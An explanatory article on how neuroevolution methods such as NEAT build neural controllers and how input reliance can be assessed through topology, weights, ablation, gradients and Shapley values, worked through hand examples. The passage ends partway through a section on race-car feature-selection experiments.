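# Which inputs does an evolved neural controller rely on? Reading topology and weights, and testing by ablation and attribution

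## How evolution builds a neural controller, and what it means to rely on an input

Neuroevolution produces artificial neural networks by mutation, recombination and selection, either instead of gradient training or alongside it. The product is most often a controller, a network that turns an agent's sensor readings into actions, such as how sharply a robot turns or which way a game character runs. The designer supplies the sensors, the motors and a score for each trial (the fitness), but doesn't need to know the right action at any given moment.

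The drawback is that someone who fits a rover with twenty sensors and evolves a controller for it doesn't decide which of them the rover will use. Mutation and selection settle that over hundreds of generations, and the only record is the network's topology (which nodes it has and which of them connect) and the weights on its connections. Many evolved networks are small enough to read connection by connection. Another approach is to switch a sensor off and see what happens. The two approaches sometimes give different answers, partly because evolved networks are untidy and partly because "relies on" can mean several things.

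### From sensor reading to action

A network consists of nodes and one-way connections between them. Input nodes hold the sensor readings, output nodes hold the action, and any nodes in between are hidden nodes. Each connection has a weight, which is just a number. Every hidden or output node multiplies each value coming in by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through an activation function that squashes it into a fixed range. Stanley (2004), in *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification*, writes this as

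yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

where xᵢ is the value at node i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from node i to node j, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Many networks also have a bias, an extra input that always equals 1. Its weight shifts a node's sum up or down whatever the sensors read.

*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) includes a network that makes a good first example. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 are sensors, node 5 is hidden and node 4 is the output. Sensor 1 feeds the output (weight 0.7) and the hidden node (0.6), sensor 2 feeds the hidden node (0.2), sensor 3 feeds the output (0.5), and the hidden node feeds the output (0.4). Suppose the sensors read 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The hidden node's sum is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58, which the sigmoid turns into 0.64. The output's sum is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 ×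 0.64 = 0.92, which the sigmoid turns into 0.71. If the output steers a car, with 0 for full left and 1 for full right, the car turns moderately right.

Their drawing also has a link from the output back to the hidden node, with weight 0.6. This link is recurrent, meaning that it carries a value from one moment to the next. With a previous output of 0.71, the hidden node's sum rises to about 1.01, and the output changes from 0.71 to 0.72 even though the three readings are the same. In a recurrent network, a reading can therefore keep affecting behaviour after the sensor has stopped reporting it, which complicates any test that switches a sensor off halfway through a trial.

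### NEAT, step by step

That network comes from the paper that introduced NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves wiring and weights together. NEAT stores each network as a genome with two lists. Node genes list the inputs, hidden nodes and outputs. Each connection gene describes one link by its source node, target node, weight, enabled flag and innovation number. A disabled link stays in the genome but carries no signal in the network. The innovation number comes from a global counter that goes up by one whenever a mutation creates a new connection gene, and the gene keeps its number in every descendant. If the same link arises twice in one generation, both copies get the same number.

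Most mutations change weights. In Stanley and Miikkulainen's experiments, an offspring had an 80% chance of weight mutation, in which case each weight had a 90% chance of a small change and a 10% chance of a new random value. In their usual population of 150, an offspring had a 5% chance of gaining a new connection and a 3% chance of gaining a new node.

The example, with its recurrent link left out, shows both structural mutations. The links and their order come from Stanley and Miikkulainen, and the weight of −0.3 on gene 7 stands in for the random number that NEAT would draw.

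| Innovation number | Link | Weight | Start | After adding a connection | After adding a node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1→4 | 0.7 | on | on | on |
| 2 | 2→4 | −0.5 | off | off | off |
| 3 | 3→4 | 0.5 | on | on | off |
| 4 | 2→5 | 0.2 | on | on | on |
| 5 | 5→4 | 0.4 | on | on | on |
| 6 | 1→5 | 0.6 | on | on | on |
| 7 | 3→5 | −0.3 | – | on | on |
| 8 | 3→6 | 1.0 | – | – | on |
| 9 | 6→4 | 0.5 | – | – | on |

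The add-connection mutation joins two unconnected nodes, here sensor 3 and the hidden node. On the earlier readings, this changes the output only from 0.714 to 0.713. The add-node mutation turns off an existing link, here 3→4, and puts a new node in its place. The link into the new node gets weight 1, and the link out of it gets the old link's weight.

Stanley and Miikkulainen chose those two weights to keep the disturbance small, though in this example it isn't tiny: the output goes from 0.713 to 0.748. A sigmoid node that receives zero still puts out 0.5, so the new node adds a constant to the steering even when sensor 3 is silent. Sensor 3's pull along this route also drops to about a quarter of what it was, although the weights on the route still multiply to 0.5. (NEAT's own sigmoid is steeper, with 4.9x in place of x, and with that curve the pull stays roughly the same. The added constant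 remains.)

The next step is crossover, which combines genes from two parent networks. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden nodes in a different order, so a naive cross between parents laid out as A, B, C and C, B, A may yield C, B, C, which lacks A. NEAT instead lines up genes by innovation number. Where both parents have a gene, the child takes either version at random. Genes that only one parent has are "disjoint" if their numbers fall within the other parent's range and "excess" if they lie beyond it, and the child takes these from the fitter parent. If a shared gene is turned off in either parent, the child's copy has a 75% chance of being off.

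These rules can by accident disconnect a sensor that both parents used. Suppose we cross the six-gene network with its nine-gene descendant, and the six-gene parent is fitter. The child gets none of genes 7, 8 and 9, and three times out of four its copy of gene 3 is off. In those cases the child has no working link from sensor 3. If that does no harm in the task, the child's descendants may also do without the sensor.

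A new node or link usually lowers fitness at first, before its weights have had time to adjust, so NEAT shields new structure by dividing the population into species. The measure of how far apart two genomes lie is the compatibility distance

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W̄

where E counts the excess genes, D counts the disjoint genes, W̄ is the average weight difference between matching genes, and N is the number of genes in the larger genome (or simply 1 when both have fewer than 20). The constants set how much each part matters; in most of the original experiments c₁ and c₂ were 1 and c₃ was 0.4. For the six-gene and nine-gene networks E is 3 and everything else is zero, so δ = 3. That is exactly the threshold those experiments used, and any drift in the shared weights would put the two into different species.

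NEAT compares each new genome with one representative of each existing species and places it in the first species whose representative is within the threshold. If there is none, the genome starts a new species. NEAT then divides each network's fitness by the size of its species and gives each species offspring in proportion to its total adjusted fitness. This keeps a large species from crowding out the rest, and a new network competes mainly with others in its species.

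Evolution usually starts from simple networks with no hidden nodes and every input wired directly to every output, though some variants start with only a few of the input links. Under the standard start, a link from a sensor is not evidence that evolution selected that sensor, because the link was there before the first trial.

### Why unused structure survives

Fitness depends only on what the agent does, so two networks that produce the same actions earn the same fitness, even if one has many unnecessary nodes and connections. Stanley and Miikkulainen acknowledge that larger networks lose no fitness for their size. They rejected a size penalty because it is hard to know how large the penalty should be for a given problem.

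"Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies" also describes the structure NEAT adds as "always justified", since only useful additions survive evaluation. Its results on XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, support a weaker claim. One hidden node is enough for XOR. NEAT solved the problem in all 100 runs, but the solutions averaged 2.35 hidden nodes, and only 22 runs found the one-node version. The surplus nodes weren't necessarily idle, since they may have shared the work with others. But an addition that does nothing can also survive if it is harmless and the rest of its genome does well. Speciation helps it last, because its network competes mainly with similar ones.

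Cancelling structure is harder to spot. Suppose two hidden nodes each receive the same sensor with weight 1, and feed the output with weights +0.8 and −0.8. Together they contribute exactly zero, whatever the sensor reading. Removing the node with the negative output weight raises the output's sum by 0.40 to 0.58 for readings between 0 and 1, which could well ruin the steering. Selection tends to preserve the pair because a mutation that breaks only one half does damage. Someone who tests the nodes one at a time will conclude that both are vital, even though the network would behave identically with both removed.

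Repeating evolution from scratch helps separate the features a task requires from those that arose by accident. Stanley and Miikkulainen evolved controllers that push a cart to keep two hinged poles upright, with no velocity readings. All the solutions had the same pattern of signs on their direct input-to-output links, while the number of hidden nodes varied from zero to two. The shared sign pattern is therefore a much better candidate for what the task requires than any particular number of hidden nodes.

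The 2002 method could add structure but had no mutation for deleting it. Newer set-ups often have one. Meliani, Slimani and Khoulji (2026), in *NEAT-NC*, evolved recurrent path-planning controllers with 21 inputs, and list a deletion rate of 0.2 for both connections and nodes. Deletion can leave networks with very few connections. Alcaraz-Herrera, Balaz and colleagues (2025), in *NEAT and HyperNEAT Based Design for Soft Actuator Controllers*, used NEAT to time the contractions of a simulated soft actuator, a block of flexible material. The network takes four numbers for each small cube of the block (three coordinates and the type of material) and returns the timing for that cube. The fittest networks averaged two or three connections, compared with 33 to 43 for HyperNEAT, a NEAT variant that sets the weights of a larger, pre-arranged network.

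In one of their conditions, the networks averaged two connections and three hidden nodes. In a network with exactly those counts, at most two of the four inputs can reach the output, and at most one hidden node can lie on a path from an input to the output. So even a controller this small can contain parts that pass nothing on, and in this unusual case the wiring alone proves that some inputs play no role.

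The rover controller in *NEAT-Driven Autonomous Rover Navigation in Complex Environments* (Shrestha and Bhattarai, 2025) started with far more inputs: 720 laser distance readings, a compass and a few other signals. The rover had to visit every target room of a simulated burning building and get back out. The best controller had five hidden nodes and about 50 weights, and succeeded in 92% of 50 trials. A network trained by reinforcement learning (gradient training on a reward signal) succeeded 90% of the time with more than 10,000 weights. In the evolved controller, many laser readings had lost their connections, which Shrestha and Bhattarai take as a sign that NEAT had selected the useful ones.

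That may be right, but readings half a degree apart carry nearly the same information, so losing one has little effect even if its direction matters a great deal. The count of 50 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the description. If all the inputs start wired to both outputs, the first networks have well over 1,400 links, and a mutation that deletes one link at a time cannot reduce that to 50 in the run's 200 generations. Either the count leaves something out or the starting networks were sparser than described.

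### Evolving the weights alone

In many systems, a person chooses the network's topology and evolution sets only the weights. Díez and Aznar (2026) did this for a swarm of robots that steer by camera in *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, reasoning that evolving the topology enlarges the search and takes too much computation. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, also dropped the fitness score. Their simulated creatures have fixed networks of 10,000 to 25,000 parameters. A child's network is its parent's plus random noise, and selection consists of surviving long enough to reproduce.

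Evolution strategies, a related family of methods, keep one central set of weights, score many noisy copies of it, and shift the centre towards the noise that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant fast enough to train networks with billions of parameters, using populations of up to about a million.

When a controller's wiring is fixed as a fully connected network, its topology can't show which inputs matter, because every input has a path to every output by design. The evidence has to come from the weights or from experiments.

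### Four questions about one input

"The controller relies on its compass" could be an answer to any of these:

- Does a path lead from the compass to an output?
- Does changing the compass reading ever change the action?
- Does performance fall when someone disables the compass?
- Could a controller evolved without a compass do as well?

In the strict sense, an agent relies on an input to the extent that its performance depends on the information the input carries, in a stated task and range of situations. This is the question about performance, and the other questions are easy to mistake for it.

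A path is a chain of enabled connections from the input to an output, and finding one requires only the wiring diagram. If there is no path, the input cannot affect the action, so disabling it cannot affect performance. An input may still have no effect when a path exists. For example, the cancelling pair of hidden nodes provides two paths whose effects sum to zero.

Whether the action ever changes depends on how the agent converts its outputs into actions. In the nine-gene example, raising sensor 3 increases the output slightly from 0.75. A car that steers in proportion to the output would turn a little more sharply, but a car that turns right whenever the output is above 0.5 would behave as before. An input may also affect the action on only a few readings, so a handful of tests that show no change doesn't establish that it never does.

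An input can change the action without affecting performance, if the changes are too small or come at moments when they don't affect the outcome. Finding out whether it matters requires disabling it and running the task, and the result depends on how the input is disabled and which situations are tested. Disabling a sensor means feeding the network some other value in its place, and even zero can leave a contribution to the output. With sensor 3 at zero, node 6 in the example still puts out 0.5 and adds 0.25 to the output's sum, whereas cutting the link from node 6 removes that contribution. In one outdoor scenario, Shrestha and Bhattarai's rover had a detector for heat and toxic gas. Disabling it in a test on ground with no fire or leak would cause no loss in performance, whether or not the rover needs it elsewhere.

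Re-evolution, which means evolving fresh controllers without the input, tests whether the task requires that input more than whether any one controller relies on it. In pole balancing, NEAT tried an average of 3,600 networks before finding a solution when given the velocities of the cart and poles, and 33,184 without them. (The comparison isn't clean, because the harder version used a larger population and a score that punished wobbling.) One of the solutions found without velocities has a hidden node with a link to itself, which uses successive pole angles to determine whether the poles are falling towards or away from each other. A controller that relies on velocity readings might well drop the poles as soon as it lost them, even though a recurrent network can solve the task by recovering what it needs from the angles.

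Sometimes extra inputs are a burden. Charterton, Borg and Ekárt (2026), in *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, used NEAT to evolve foragers with ten different sets of inputs, in 20,000 runs. The foragers ate whatever they touched, food or poison. The inputs could include the position of the nearest item, whether it was food or poison, the forager's own energy, and the position and energy signal of another forager.

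The most successful input set was the smallest one that included information about items. It gave only the position of the nearest item, not whether it was poison. Direct links from that position to the two movement outputs were enough, and about a tenth of the successful runs with such inputs met the target in the first generation, before any mutation. Foragers that could sense other foragers but not items almost never met it. In this world, then, the item's position is nearly indispensable and the other inputs are unnecessary. However, runs lasted only 120 generations, and each extra input adds weights that have to evolve, so larger sets may have done worse partly because they evolved more slowly, not because the extra information was useless.

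Bejjani and colleagues found the opposite for a compass. Their creatures need water, and food builds up inland as other creatures wander ashore and die there. In one typical run on a beach map, a population without a compass died out after about 185,000 steps. With a compass, creatures evolved to walk inland, eat and return to the water, and on the larger beach maps this happened in every run. These trips also appeared in all four runs on an island map, but in only two of four around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that this is because walking straight east or west on the island always leads back to water, while no rule that simple works around the lake.

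## A four-input controller worked by hand, where the weights mislead

The controller below has four sensors and is small enough to work through on paper. Its output is

output = h₃ + 3C − 3h₁ + 2h₂

and its three hidden nodes are

h₁ = C, h₂ = max(0, 8D − 20), h₃ = min(1, A + B)

All four readings lie between 0 and 1. A and B are always equal, as the readings of two light sensors side by side might be. Suppose the output sets a robot's speed, from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed).

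C reaches the output by two paths, directly with weight 3 and through h₁ with weight −3. D feeds h₂ with weight 8, but h₂ has a bias of −20 and outputs 0 unless its sum is positive. A and B each feed h₃ with weight 1, and h₃ outputs their sum, capped at 1.

In the formula, the two C terms cancel for every value of C. Since D is at most 1, 8D − 20 is at most −12, so h₂ is always 0. The output is therefore min(1, A + B). The speed depends on the light level that A and B both measure, and C and D have no effect.

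Now take a moment when all four sensors read 1, so the output is 1 + 3 − 3 + 0 = 1. The usual methods give these results:

| Method | What it computes | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute path sum | Product of the weights along each path, minus signs dropped, added up | 1 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Signed path sum | The same with the signs kept | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Gradient | Change in output per unit of a tiny change in the input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
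| Single ablation | Fall in output when one input goes to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint ablation | Fall in output when A and B both go to zero | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair | – | – |
| Shapley value | Average change from adding the input, over all orders | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient averaged on the way up from zero, times the reading | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

### Path products and gradients

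D has one path to the output, and its weights multiply to 8 × 2 = 16. C has two paths, with products 3 and 1 × (−3) = −3, which add up to 6 if the signs are ignored and 0 if they are kept. A and B have one path each, with product 1. With or without the signs, D scores far higher than the two sensors that actually set the speed.

The gradient with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that reading changes slightly and the others stay put. The chain rule of calculus ties it to the path products:

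∂output/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths from i of (product of the weights × product of the node slopes)

A node's slope is how much its value changes per unit of change in its incoming sum, at the current readings. The signed path sum equals the gradient only if every slope is 1. Node h₁ has slope 1, so C's path sum equals its gradient. Node h₂ is off and has slope 0, so D's path sum is 16 but its gradient is 8 × 0 × 2 = 0. Node h₃ has an incoming sum of 2 and is saturated at its maximum of 1, so its slope is also 0, and so are the gradients for A and B.

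The zero gradient is right for D but misleading for A and B, and the gradient at this one moment can't distinguish the two cases. Measuring the gradient at more moments helps. If the light level varies evenly between 0 and 1, A and B have gradient 1 half the time, while D's gradient is always 0. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) describes software that computes the gradient at every sample in a data set and reports its mean, standard deviation and root mean square. The root mean square here would be 0.71 for A and B and 0 for C and D, which is the correct ranking.

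If the robot only encountered light levels above ½, the gradients would always be zero. But the speed would never change either, so any fixed reading above ½ would work as well as a working sensor.

The mean gradient alone can miss an input that a network relies on. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network on data where Y = X₁² − 0.5X₂ plus noise, and a third input, X₃, had no effect. The mean gradient was −0.005 for X₁ and −0.003 for X₃. The mean for X₁ was close to zero because increasing X₁ raises the output when X₁ is positive and lowers it when X₁ is negative, so the gradients nearly cancel. The root mean square of the gradient was 1.94 for X₁ and 0.03 for X₃.

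### Switching sensors off

Single ablation also misses A and B. With A at zero, h₃ = min(1, 0 + 1) is still 1, and the same goes for B. With both at zero the robot stops. This is redundancy: either sensor alone can do the job. (The replacement value matters as well, since with both sensors set to ½ instead of zero, the speed would stay at 1.)

The moment in the table is the worst case for single ablation. At a light level of 0.7, the gradient is still zero, but losing A cuts the speed from 1 to 0.7. At 0.3, it cuts the speed from 0.6 to 0.3. Averaged over all light levels, losing one sensor lowers the speed by 0.25 and losing both lowers it by 0.75. The joint drop is larger than the two single drops combined (0.5), which is a sign of redundancy.

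Ablating parts of the network instead of inputs creates the opposite problem for C, as it did for the earlier pair of cancelling hidden nodes. Removing h₁ raises the output to 4, and cutting C's direct link lowers it to −2.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with redundancy by testing each input in every possible company. Start with all inputs at zero and switch them on one by one, in some order. Each input gets credit for the change in output when its turn comes, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all orders:

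φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual readings and the rest are zero. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For A, the change is 1 if B is still off and 0 if B is already on. The sets without B are the empty set, {C}, {D} and {C, D}, with fractions ¼, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, so A gets their sum, ½. B gets ½ by the same calculation. C and D never change the output, so they get 0. The exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ combinations of n inputs, which is 16 here but over a million for 20 inputs, so studies of larger networks estimate the values by sampling.

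Integrated gradients get around saturation in a different way. They raise all the readings together from a baseline x′, here zero, to their actual values x, and average the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂output/∂xᵢ dt, with the gradient at the point x′ + t(x − x′)

A's gradient is 1 for the first half of the climb, while A + B is below 1, and 0 for the second half. Its average is therefore ½, and so is B's. C's two paths cancel throughout, and h₂ never switches on.

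For both methods, the shares add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline, which is 1 here. But the effect of losing a sensor with a share of ½ depends on how the controller combines its inputs. For example, it could combine A and B as min(1, A + B), ½A + ½B or A × B. When both sensors read 1, all three formulas give an output of 1, and both methods assign ½ each to A and B. Losing A alone leaves the speed unchanged with the first formula, halves it with the second and reduces it to zero with the third. Shapley values therefore need to be supplemented with single ablations to show what happens when a sensor fails.

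### Two sensors that always agree

Because A and B always agree, the robot's behaviour fixes only the sum of their two weights. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 gives exactly the same speed at every light level. Three such versions of h₃ come out very differently at full light:

| Node h₃ | Signed path sum (A, B) | Fall without A | Fall without B | Fall without both | Shapley values (A, B) |
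|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, A + B) | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ |
| min(1, 2A) | 2, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| min(1, 5A − 3B) | 5, −3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.5, −1.5 |

Selection can't choose among these versions as long as the sensors agree perfectly, so which one evolves is an accident of mutation. (Real sensors differ by a little noise, which gives selection some reason to avoid the third version, since it magnifies the difference.) Every method that treats A and B separately describes the accident. Switching off one sensor, or moving it alone in a Shapley calculation, also feeds the network a combination of readings that never occurs in the task. The joint ablation gives 1 for every pair of weights that adds up to 2. (The fall without B is also the same in all three rows, but with min(1, 2B) it would be 1 instead of 0.)

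The problem also arises when inputs agree only partly. Fluri (2024), in *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks*, compared several importance methods on prediction tasks and found that they did well when the inputs had little correlation and considerably worse as the correlation rose. Adding irrelevant inputs did little harm. For a rover with hundreds of laser readings half a degree apart, it therefore makes more sense to ablate all the beams facing one direction together than to ablate single beams.

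### Readings outside the tested range

C and D both have Shapley value 0, but for different reasons. C's paths cancel at any reading. D has no effect only because its readings are too low to switch on h₂, which requires 8D to exceed 20, or D to exceed 2.5. If D could reach 3, h₂ would be 4 and the output would rise from 1 to 9. D's gradient there would be 16, exactly its path product, and its Shapley value would be 8. The conclusion that D doesn't matter therefore holds for readings between 0 and 1 and doesn't extend to a faulty sensor or a new environment that produces a reading of 3.

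Suppose D ranged evenly from 0 to 3. Its gradient would be 0 for five sixths of the readings and 16 for the rest, with a mean of 2.7, a root mean square of 6.5 and a maximum of 16. How important D looks would depend on the choice of average. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, plot the whole family of averages,

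(mean of |gradient|^α)^(1/α)

for α from 1 up to infinity, where the average becomes the maximum. An input that matters only in a narrow region has a curve that starts low and climbs steeply.

Their test case was the function X₁² + 2X₂ + 0.1·∛X₃. The cube root is extremely steep near zero, so X₃ had by far the highest maximum, while permutation (shuffling an input's values) and SHAP (a widely used method based on Shapley values) gave it little importance. The researchers count this against the two older methods, which seems too harsh here. X₃'s slope is steep only over a tiny interval, so its term changes by just 0.2 as X₃ goes from −1 to 1, while X₂'s term changes by 4 over the same range. D is different because its slope stays steep at all readings above 2.5.

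### What the wiring alone proves

C and D both have paths to the output but neither affects the speed, so a path doesn't prove that the controller uses an input. A missing path does rule out any influence. Suppose we mark a sensor and every node that can be reached from it through enabled links. If the output is unmarked, every link into it comes from an unmarked node, and the same is true of each of those nodes, so changing the sensor's reading changes none of their values. This holds for any weights, activation functions and range of readings, so it is the only conclusion in this example that requires no numbers.

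It covers only influence through the network. If the software divides all the readings by the largest one before they reach the input nodes, a sensor with no links can still change the values that the other input nodes receive.

Recurrent links leave this proof intact, because the same argument applies at each time step. They do spoil the path sums, since a path can go round a loop any number of times. In the small NEAT network from Stanley and Miikkulainen, sensor 1 reaches the output directly (0.7) and through the hidden node (0.6 × 0.4), for a sum of 0.94. With the recurrent link in place, a signal can go from the output back to the hidden node and return, which multiplies it by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 each time. The full sum is

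0.94 × (1 + 0.24 + 0.24² + …) = 0.94 / (1 − 0.24) = 1.24

By this count the loop adds 32% to the sensor's influence. That is far too much, because the plain sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼ and each trip round the loop passes through two sigmoid nodes. The true factor per trip is at most 0.24/16 = 0.015, so the loop adds at most 1.5%. If the weights round a loop multiply to 1 or more, the sum is infinite, even though the sigmoids keep every value in the network between 0 and 1. Counting only paths up to a chosen number of time steps keeps the sum finite, but the result then depends on the cut-off.

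### Changing the units

Suppose D's sensor reported a percentage instead of a number from 0 to 1. Changing D's weight from 8 to 0.08 would keep the behaviour exactly the same, but D's path product would drop from 16 to 0.16. The change of units alone would move D from first place to behind A and B.

Gradients have the same weakness, and Pizarroso and colleagues advise putting all inputs on a common scale before computing them. *engGNN* (2026) computes an importance score from the connection weights of a network that classifies diseases from molecular data. To put the inputs on a common scale, it subtracts each input's mean and divides by its standard deviation before training. Ablation, Shapley values and integrated gradients don't need this correction, as long as the replacement value is converted to the same units as the reading. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural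 Network Feature Attribution* (2024), a simulation study, includes scaling among the choices that affect the quality of an explanation.

Putting the inputs on a common scale doesn't help with D in the original network, because all four already run from 0 to 1. The change of units is harmless only in a finished controller. During evolution, NEAT draws weight changes from the same range for every link, so a sensor that reports in percent starts out with a hundred times the influence of one that reports from 0 to 1, and evolution may well produce a different controller.

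### Garson's and Olden's measures

Two weight-based measures have a long history outside neuroevolution, mainly in ecology and engineering. Both are for a network with one hidden layer. Write wᵢⱼ for the weight from input i to hidden node j, and vⱼ for the weight from hidden node j to the output. In the notation of *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021), slightly adapted, they are

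Garson: Gᵢ = Σⱼ ( |wᵢⱼ vⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ vⱼ| )

Olden: Oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Garson's measure (1991) is each input's share of the absolute path products through each hidden node, summed over the hidden nodes and divided by the total so that the inputs sum to 100%. Olden's measure, also called the connection weight method, is the signed path sum from the table.

The main objection to Garson's measure, which Kingston, Maier and Lambert point out in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, is that it uses absolute values. An input like C, which raises the output through one hidden node and lowers it through another, therefore gains importance when it should lose it.

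The output weight vⱼ also cancels out of the formula because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a hidden node that barely affects the output counts as much as any other. *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites* prints the formula without output weights, which gives the same result. *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution* multiplies each share by the output weight, so "Garson's algorithm" can refer to two different calculations.

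Neither version can handle direct links from input to output. The R code published as *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* stops with an error when it detects them and recommends Olden's method. This limitation rules out most NEAT networks, which usually start with only direct links. The four-sensor controller can still be measured if C's direct link is replaced with a hidden node that copies C and feeds the output with weight 3. The controller's behaviour stays the same, and the measures are as follows.

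| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garson, output weights cancelling | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 25% |
| Garson, shares times absolute output weight | 5.6% | 5.6% | 66.7% | 22.2% |
| Garson, shares times signed output weight | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Olden | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 |

Every row ranks a useless sensor first. Garson's measure also depends on how many nodes perform the same computation. Splitting the new node into two copies, each with half the output weight, doesn't change the robot's behaviour but raises C from 50% to 60% in the first row. Evolved networks often have surplus nodes like these.

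Olden's measure has done much better on simulated data than in this example. An earlier comparison of methods had used real ecological data, where nobody knew the true importance of the variables. In response, *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) generated data with known relationships and checked how well each method recovered the true ranking. Olden's measure, which the paper calls the connection weight method, reached an average similarity of 0.92, against 0.28 to 0.74 for the others. Garson's measure, the most popular in ecology at the time, came last.

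In *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, Fischer (2015) objected that most such comparisons shared methodological flaws. In a simulation designed to avoid these flaws, Fischer found Garson's measure preferable to Olden's in every sample.

The two verdicts contradict each other, and it's easy to build networks that favour either measure. C favours Olden's because its paths cancel. A robot that brakes in proportion to its distance from a line, on either side, favours Garson's. If x is the signed distance, one hidden node computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and both feed the brake with weight 1. The signed sum is 1 − 1 = 0, although x is the only thing that controls the brake. The two paths have opposite signs but are never active at the same time, so they don't cancel. A simulation with mostly straight-line relationships will tend to make Olden's measure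 look better, and one with many V-shaped or U-shaped relationships will tend to make Garson's look better, which may partly explain the disagreement.

Rankings also shift from one trained network to the next, since different starting weights lead to different importance values. *Evaluation of feature selection methods based on artificial neural network weights* (Luíza da Costa, Dias de Lima and Barbosa, 2021) found that the rankings from Garson's and Olden's measures were fairly stable on artificial data but considerably less so on real data. Pizarroso and colleagues likewise describe Olden's measure as heavily dependent on starting weights and network structure. They trained 50 networks at each of three sizes and found that the gradient measures hardly varied once a network had enough hidden nodes to fit the data. But their three inputs were independent. With sensors like A and B, networks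 that fit equally well can have quite different gradients, as the three versions of h₃ do.

Weights are even harder to interpret in deeper networks. *An Explainable Deep Learning-based Prognostic Model for Rotating Machinery* (2020) extends Olden's sum backwards through several layers, but recommends this method only for networks with few layers, because it leaves out the activation functions. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* uses a multi-layer version to rank genes by their importance for blood pressure, but notes that no importance method is a gold standard.

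Kingston and colleagues show that weights can be badly misleading in an ordinary trained network. They generated a time series in which each value is 0.3 times the previous value, minus 0.6 times the value four steps back, minus 0.5 times the value nine steps back, plus noise. One network received only those three earlier values, had no hidden nodes, and learned weights of 0.32, −0.68 and −0.56. Another received the last 15 values and had two hidden nodes. Its largest signed path sums, 3.50 and 3.53, were for the values 12 and 13 steps back, which are not in the formula. The sums for the three values in the formula were 0.87, −1.34 and −0.99. Yet the two networks had nearly equal errors, 0.544 and 0.542, and their outputs nearly coincided on a plot.

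Their remedy was a test against chance, adapted from Olden and a co-author. They shuffled the target values so that there was nothing to learn, retrained the network many times, and recorded the signed path sums. They kept an input only if its real sum exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones. After several rounds of removing inputs and retraining, only the three correct inputs remained. An equivalent test in neuroevolution would be to evolve a batch of controllers with random fitness scores and see how large a sensor's weights become through mutation alone. If these unselected controllers often had a weight of 8 on D too, that weight would be much weaker evidence that the evolved controller relies on D.

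## Race-car controllers that choose their own sensors

FS-NEAT (Feature Selective NEAT) starts each network with a single link from a randomly chosen input to a randomly chosen output, whereas NEAT usually starts with every input connected to every output. Each remaining input is unused until a mutation connects it, and the new link lasts only if the networks that have it keep reproducing.

*Automatic Feature Selection in Neuroevolution* (Whiteson, Stone and colleagues, 2005) introduced FS-NEAT and tested it on a simulated race car. FS-NEAT learned faster than ordinary NEAT and ended up driving better, with smaller networks and fewer inputs. Its performance held up as choosing the inputs became harder. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Successors of "NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies"* (Papavasileiou, Cornelis and Jansen, 2020) describes the inputs whose links survive as "the relevant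 inputs". Later experiments let us count how often the surviving inputs are relevant.

### A race track with useless inputs

Wright, Loscalzo and Yu (2011), in *Embedded Incremental Feature Selection for Reinforcement Learning*, reused the sensor layout and scoring of the 2005 experiment. Rangefinders, spaced evenly from the car's left side round the front to its right, measure the distance to the edge of the track. The network receives these distances and the car's speed, and its two outputs set the desired speed and direction. The score is

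S = 2d − r

where d is the distance travelled and r is the damage, which builds up while the car is off the track. A trial ends after 2,000 time steps, or earlier if the car takes too much damage.

Wright and colleagues then added useless inputs, each returning a random number between −1 and 1. Every version of the problem had five relevant inputs and 5, 25, 45 or 95 useless ones, so we can count both the relevant inputs that a method missed and the useless ones that it kept.

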